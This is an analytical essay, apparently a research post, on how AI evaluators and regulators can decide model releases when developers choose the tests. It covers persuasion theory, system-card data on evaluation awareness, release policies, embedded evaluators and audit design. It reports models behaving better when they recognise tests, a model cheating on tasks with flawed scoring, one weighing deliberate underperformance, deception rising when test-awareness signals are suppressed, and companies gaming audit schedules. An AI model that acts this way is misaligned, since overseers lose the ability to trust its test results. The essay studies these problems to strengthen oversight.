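The proof starts from the combined score of the human and the AI, which is at most 1 for each unsafe part and 2 for each safe part. With 3 safe parts on average, they can't score more than 13 in total.

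The AI can guarantee itself a good share of this by drawing a second, made-up description of the system at random from the prior and telling the human only that one of the two descriptions is true. The human then considers them equally likely and, if ties are broken in the AI's favor, guesses "safe" for every part that is safe in either description. These are 51% of parts, which gives the AI 5.1 points. An AI that persuades optimally scores at least this much, so the human scores at most 7.9. The general limit is looser because it has to hold for every prior.

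The result sets an upper limit on how much the human can gain, but does not guarantee any gain. It also assumes that the AI commits to a rule the human knows. When a model behaves well only in tests it recognises, evaluators are not told its rule and have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

### How often current models recognise tests

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell that researchers were testing it. Newer models show more signs of this.

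In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness linked to a concrete choice it made. The figure comes from the model's system card, released in November 2026, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. For each transcript, an AI investigator examines the model's internal workings, and a judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts transcripts that score 6 or higher, which requires a link to a concrete choice.

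OpenAI also reported a rise in evaluation awareness in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The trade publication Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

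The 41.1% and 43% figures come from different tests and different ways of counting, so they don't show which company's models recognise more tests. Neither is an estimate of r, the chance that a particular kind of unsafe model passes a test because it recognises the test.

The true rates may also be higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

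### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Kovařík and colleagues give an early example in which Claude 3.7 recognised a test and considered giving wrong answers on purpose, because a high score would have prevented its release, but decided to answer correctly.

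If a hidden unsafe model doesn't always behave better when it recognises a test, r is the chance that it recognises the test multiplied by the chance that it then behaves better. A model that recognises 80% of tests but changes its behaviour in only a quarter of those has an r of 0.2, which is low enough for the 5% rule.

Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A transcript that counts towards the 43% may involve a harmless choice, such as pointing out that the situation looks like a test. Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model considers the scenario fictional and takes risks it would avoid in real life.

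*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that offers some evidence on both sides. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable.

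| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model's behaviour hardly changed, which supports the objection. The newer model took the shortcut about 80% less often. The experiment covered one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Being told about a test also differs from recognising one unaided. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the line, the comparison would understate the effect.

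Peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks built to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, so its low rate on the tempting tasks may make it look more honest than it is.

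Anthropic has tried a more direct check by suppressing a model's internal signals associated with tests and observing what changes. An earlier Mythos model behaved slightly worse when these signals were suppressed. Suppressing them in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it had in previous models.

If the hidden unsafe models in the example recognised every test and reacted as strongly as Fable 5.2 did to the added line, r would be about 0.8 and a passing model would have a 10% chance of being unsafe. If they reacted as weakly as Fable 5.1 did, the chance would be about 1%. A regulator with a 5% rule would refuse every model in the first case and approve every passing model in the second. The regulator therefore needs to know how strongly models react to a test as well as how often they recognise one.

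## AI release rules and the evaluators who choose the tests

The AI regulator in the examples so far is imaginary. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable models still decide when to release them, and they choose most of the tests they base that decision on. Outside evaluators have recently gained more access, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a law that makes testing mandatory. How much these changes would limit a developer's influence depends on who picks the tests and what counts as passing.

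### Release standards written in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that elects some of the directors) only if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already create.

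The policy's standard of safety is "a strong argument". For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, its developer should argue strongly that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic attaches no test score or probability to "strong" or "significantly", explaining that it cannot yet say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to follow it on its own. The original 2023 policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic then committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

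The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also relies on written descriptions. It rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

The law adds little precision. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe but doesn't specify a probability. In the terms of a quantile rule, California has fixed the required level t but not q. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed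 under the accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

A median rule therefore at best approximates how these companies decide. The limit on approvals still holds if the decision-maker in practice accepts some chance q of falling short, even if nobody has written q down. But an unwritten q is hard to commit to, and a developer can argue about it after seeing the results.

A regulator who uses a safety standard stated in words may approve many more or fewer unsafe models depending on how the words are read. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 grades many claims in words, and calls one kind of hidden, severe misalignment "very unlikely". US intelligence analysts use that phrase for anything from 5% to 20%. Suppose 30% of models are safe and a regulator approves a model when it is "very unlikely" to be unsafe. If the regulator takes the phrase to mean at most 5%, the unsafe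 models a developer can get approved make up at most 1.6% of all models. If the regulator takes it to mean at most 20%, the limit is 7.5%. Other claims in the report are about "expected harm", which is a mean, so neither a quantile rule nor a mean rule fully describes Anthropic's reasoning.

Some published estimates of AI risk report the median of many people's answers rather than the median of one person's belief. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 14%. A regulator that considered every respondent equally likely to be right should put the chance of disaster at the mean. If it accepted at most a 10% chance, it would refuse a release if it used the mean and approve it if it used the median.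 The theorem on posterior quantiles does not cover this choice, because it concerns what one person believes after a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

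OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The agreed scope of an evaluation partly determines which tests an evaluator can run. Even an honest evaluator that may examine only how a company monitors its models can't report that one of those models is good at designing viruses. Broad access makes it easier to investigate unexpected results. Delay matters most when the model is released before the report arrives, since a report that comes two months after launch can't inform the decision to launch.

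Redactions are harmless if the company would make the same ones whatever the evaluator found. If it redacts more when the findings are bad, the redactions become selective disclosure. Readers of the public version can't easily tell which is happening. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* addresses this through a separate review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must legally withhold, and Anthropic asks them to state publicly whether its redactions hide anything important to their disagreements with the report. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

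Anthropic is required to commission this review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The reviewers judge an argument that Anthropic's staff wrote and based largely on tests they chose. The reviewers can say the evidence is too weak, but their role under the policy does not include running missing tests.

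All this access also depends on the companies' consent. An evaluator that expects to negotiate another agreement next year has some reason not to embarrass the company, even if it is completely free to publish this year.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to require much of this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

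- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
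- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

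The second principle would change the most, because it takes the choice of test away from the developer. Developers would keep some of that choice if they could pick among licensed testers. In the invented example with three safety levels, the strict test led to approval for 46% of models and the intermediate test for 59%. If one licensed company offered each test, developers would hire the company with the intermediate one, and testers would learn that strictness loses customers. An agency could prevent this by assigning testers to developers. Scale AI, which sells evaluations and so has an interest in the outcome, complains that model builders control what gets tested, how, and what the public learns. It wants the government to commission evaluations of the most serious risks before a crisis.

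Amodei's standard for blocking a model, "an unacceptable risk to the public", again does not specify q. Whoever writes the rules would have to choose it, and choosing 5% instead of 50% would leave a developer much less room to shape the result.

White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules that suit it, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) similarly suggests that the companies may want to block new competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, take the companies at their word and conclude that they don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they are building.

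Both could be true. A round of tests that cost $10 million would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could stop a start-up. Anthropic's recommendation to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens would help. Established companies could also benefit less visibly, by helping to write the standard tests. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show how much a technical setting can favour the models that suit it. Whatever the companies' motives, this is a reason to keep them from writing the tests, but it doesn't justify leaving testing to them.

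The proposal may not become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### Evaluators with opposed interests

A regulator could try to offset one side's choice of tests by having the other side choose tests too. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies several senders who each choose an experiment to influence the same decision-maker.

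Suppose that 30 of 100 models are safe and the regulator uses a median rule. The developer's best test passes the 30 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, and the regulator approves all 60. A rival company that wants refusals then adds a test that gives one result for a single safe model and a different result for the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are safe, which is fewer than half, so the regulator refuses them all and approvals fall from 60 to 1.

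The developer would then want to add a test too. If it picks out one unsafe model from the 59, the remaining 58 are half safe, and the regulator approves them again. One side can always gain by splitting a group further until every result shows for certain whether the model is safe. The regulator then approves exactly the 30 safe models. If it scores 1 for approving a safe model and −1 for approving an unsafe one, its average score rises from 0 to 0.3 without a stricter rule.

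Competition also helps when no perfect test exists. If the best available test is 95% accurate, the two sides end up revealing its full result, and the regulator averages 0.25. The regulator could get the same average by demanding 89% confidence, but it would then need to know the tests' accuracy beforehand and refuse models it would like to approve.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires that each side can add any test to what the other reveals. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, show that an extra sender can reduce the information revealed if the senders act in turn or cannot freely correlate their experiments. A second evaluator also doesn't help if both want approval, because neither has a reason to add to the test that gets 60 models approved.

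AI evaluation currently lacks an opposed party with both a motive to find faults and access to the model. A rival company has the motive, but no developer will let it examine an unreleased model. METR has access but gains nothing from a refusal in itself. OpenAI's four evaluators each have their own scope, so they may test four different things instead of checking one another's results. A regulator could create a motive to find faults by paying an evaluator for each serious flaw it proves, provided that someone else verifies the flaw. Without that check, the evaluator might exaggerate, which the theory rules out by assuming that nobody can distort a result.

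### Tests drawn at random from a private set

A developer that knows the test can also train its model to do well on it. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies this problem by changing the roles in the persuasion model. The evaluator, who wants what society wants, designs the test, and the developer then decides what to train for. Neither knows every task that matters, and the developer may know of dangers the evaluator has never thought of.

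They prove that an evaluator that publishes a fixed, incomplete set of tasks can't guarantee the best model for society, because the developer has no reason to work on what is missing. They propose that the evaluator keep its tasks private, draw one at random after the developer has chosen its model, and score the model on that task alone. The developer then does best by maximizing its average score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to use it.

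In a hypothetical example, a developer divides its safety work between two equally important dangers, and its score on each is the square root of the share of work spent on that danger. The evaluator has a test only for the first danger.

| Chance the developer gives to a task on the second danger | Score on the first danger | Score on the second danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the evaluator has published its task) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
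| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The evaluator improves the model's handling of a danger merely by not revealing that it can't test for that danger. But how well this works depends on the developer's beliefs, since the developer must know about the danger and think the evaluator might know about it too. The method does not cover dangers that neither side has thought of.

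Truong and colleagues' main theorem limits society's loss, compared with the best possible model, to at most 4 × B × D. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. D is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the beliefs match the true importance, D is zero and the developer builds the best model for society. Otherwise, the bound can be much larger than the actual loss. In the 30% row, D is 0.2 and B is 1, so the bound is 0.8, although the actual loss is only 0.05.

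A single random task also gives a noisy score, which is a serious problem for a regulator that has to decide about one model. Drawing k tasks from a large set cuts the variance of the score to about 1/k of the single-task variance. But if the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, the developer learns what the private set contains. When the developer starts with accurate beliefs about all the tasks that matter, the theorem's limit on its advantage grows in proportion to m/(m + n), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and n is the total number of tasks. After 200 rounds with a set of 400 tasks, that fraction is 33% if the evaluator reveals one task per round and 94% if it reveals 32.

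The evaluator can counter this by finding gaps in its set of tasks and filling them, for instance with tasks drawn from reports of failures in use. Truong and colleagues simulated the contest with 400 tasks based on how 48 AI systems answered 13,542 exam questions. The developer's advantage kept growing when the evaluator never updated its tasks, but peaked and then declined when the evaluator did. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update them rarely, which is how many public benchmarks work. Updating is slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

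The paper also gives a rule of thumb for how many tasks to use. If there are 400 pass/fail tasks, models pass about half of them, and the evaluator corrects 10% of its set each round, the formula gives about three tasks a round. A regulator would learn very little about a single model from three pass/fail results. The formula weights noise and the developer's advantage equally, but a regulator deciding on an approval would probably weight noise more heavily.

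Choosing tests at random does less to solve the original problem of a badly designed test. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin to choose between an exam with a pass mark of 0.4 and one with a pass mark of 0.7, when a safe model needs 0.7. Under a median rule, the regulator's average score is 0 with the easy exam and 0.3 with the harder one, so the coin toss gives it an average of 0.15. It would do better to use the harder exam every time. Random selection helps when developers can prepare for a known test, but it can't make up for weak tests in the set.

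Keeping tests private can make scores more misleading. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator kept its benchmarks private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it compared scores with satisfaction rather than safety. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator, so a regulator that relied on them would need somebody it trusted to inspect the whole set.

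### Release to a limited number of users

A regulator can also get evidence from real use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes that the regulator decide in two stages. If a product's expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users, observes what happens, and then either approves the product for everybody or has it withdrawn. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted a similar approach to new financial products.

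An alternative to capping the number of users is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. This fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a model would earn $50 million and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off without the model. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the model. The regulator could raise the charge to correct for the developer's optimism, but it can't observe that optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A cap on users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

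The best cap balances what the trial may teach against the harm it may do. In the model, a trial with u users produces useful information with probability (u/K)^a, where K is the number of users that makes this certain and a is between 0 and 1. If N people would use the model after full release, the best number of trial users is

u = K × (a × R × N/K)^(1/(1 − a)), up to a maximum of K.

R is the expected gain per later user from deciding with the information, divided by the expected net harm per trial user and adjusted for how much the future counts. If N is 100 million, K is 1 million, a is 0.5 and R is 0.01, the best cap is 250,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of learning something. If the expected net harm per trial user doubles, R halves and the best cap falls to 62,500.

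Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the best outcome for society in their model, where the regulator acts on expected harm, which is a mean. The quantile rules lead to different trials. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a flaw that seriously harms one user in a million. A trial with 250,000 users has a 78% chance of missing the flaw if it exists, so a trial without incident lowers the probability of the flaw only from 30% to 25%. Under a median rule, the regulator would approve the model without a trial. Under a 5% rule, it would need a trial of about 2.1 million users without incident. If the flaw exists, a trial that large would seriously harm about two users on average.

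Real use can expose a model that behaves well only when it notices signs of a test, because there are no artificial signs to notice. But if the model can tell a limited trial from a full release, it could still wait for the full release before misbehaving, just as the strategic AI in the coding example waited until it was certain it was in real use.

The developer can regain some influence by choosing the trial users. Large companies that have been its customers for years are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the users, or at least require a mix that resembles the public who will eventually use the model.

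Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the results are public and that withdrawal ends the harm, but neither is guaranteed for AI. Nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it or the developer has published its weights, the numbers that define it. A trial is also a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that could happen during it. For such dangers, the regulator needs convincing evidence before the first user gets access.

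### How developers adapt to audits

If a regulator does take control of testing and keeps checking models after release, developers will adapt to its checks. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that publishes statistics about several kinds of harm, adding random noise to each figure to protect the people in the data. The auditor can vary how accurate each figure is and how much it follows up on each one, and the developer sees these priorities before deciding which harms to reduce.

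In the example, three harms each start at 1, and society cares three times as much about the first as about either of the others. The table compares an audit that treats all three harms equally with one that gives the first harm 60% of the follow-up and most of the accuracy.

| | Importance | Harm left under an equal audit | Harm left under a focused audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
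| Second harm | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third harm | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by importance | | 4.19 | 3.97 |

The developer shifts its effort toward the harms the auditor checks most closely. This helps here because the auditor focuses on the harm that matters most. If the auditor had focused on whatever was easiest to measure, the same response could have made things worse. Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven attention worsens their measure of poorly observed harm in a simple case with two otherwise identical harms, and they show that the effect can go either way in general. Evaluators of AI models can measure hacking much more easily than deception, so developers may reduce hacking and neglect deception.

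Developers can also adapt to the timing of audits. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports on its own system in 12 rounds, four of which an auditor checks. If the company knows which four, it reports honestly in those and overstates its results in the other eight, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. A random schedule doesn't help if the auditor announces it in advance. If the auditor keeps the random schedule secret, a company that overstates its results in any three rounds has about a 75% chance that at least one of them is audited.

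An audited round may still not expose the company, because the auditor has to allow for chance, and must allow for more when the company's report rests on fewer cases. Suppose a company reports that its system handled 50% of difficult cases safely, when the true figure is 45%. With 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin for chance is about 3 percentage points, so it catches the difference. With 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points, so it doesn't. Burnat and Davidson therefore test a rule under which the auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. At 500 cases the margin is about 4.4 points, so a company can no longer hide a 5-point overstatement by supplying less evidence.
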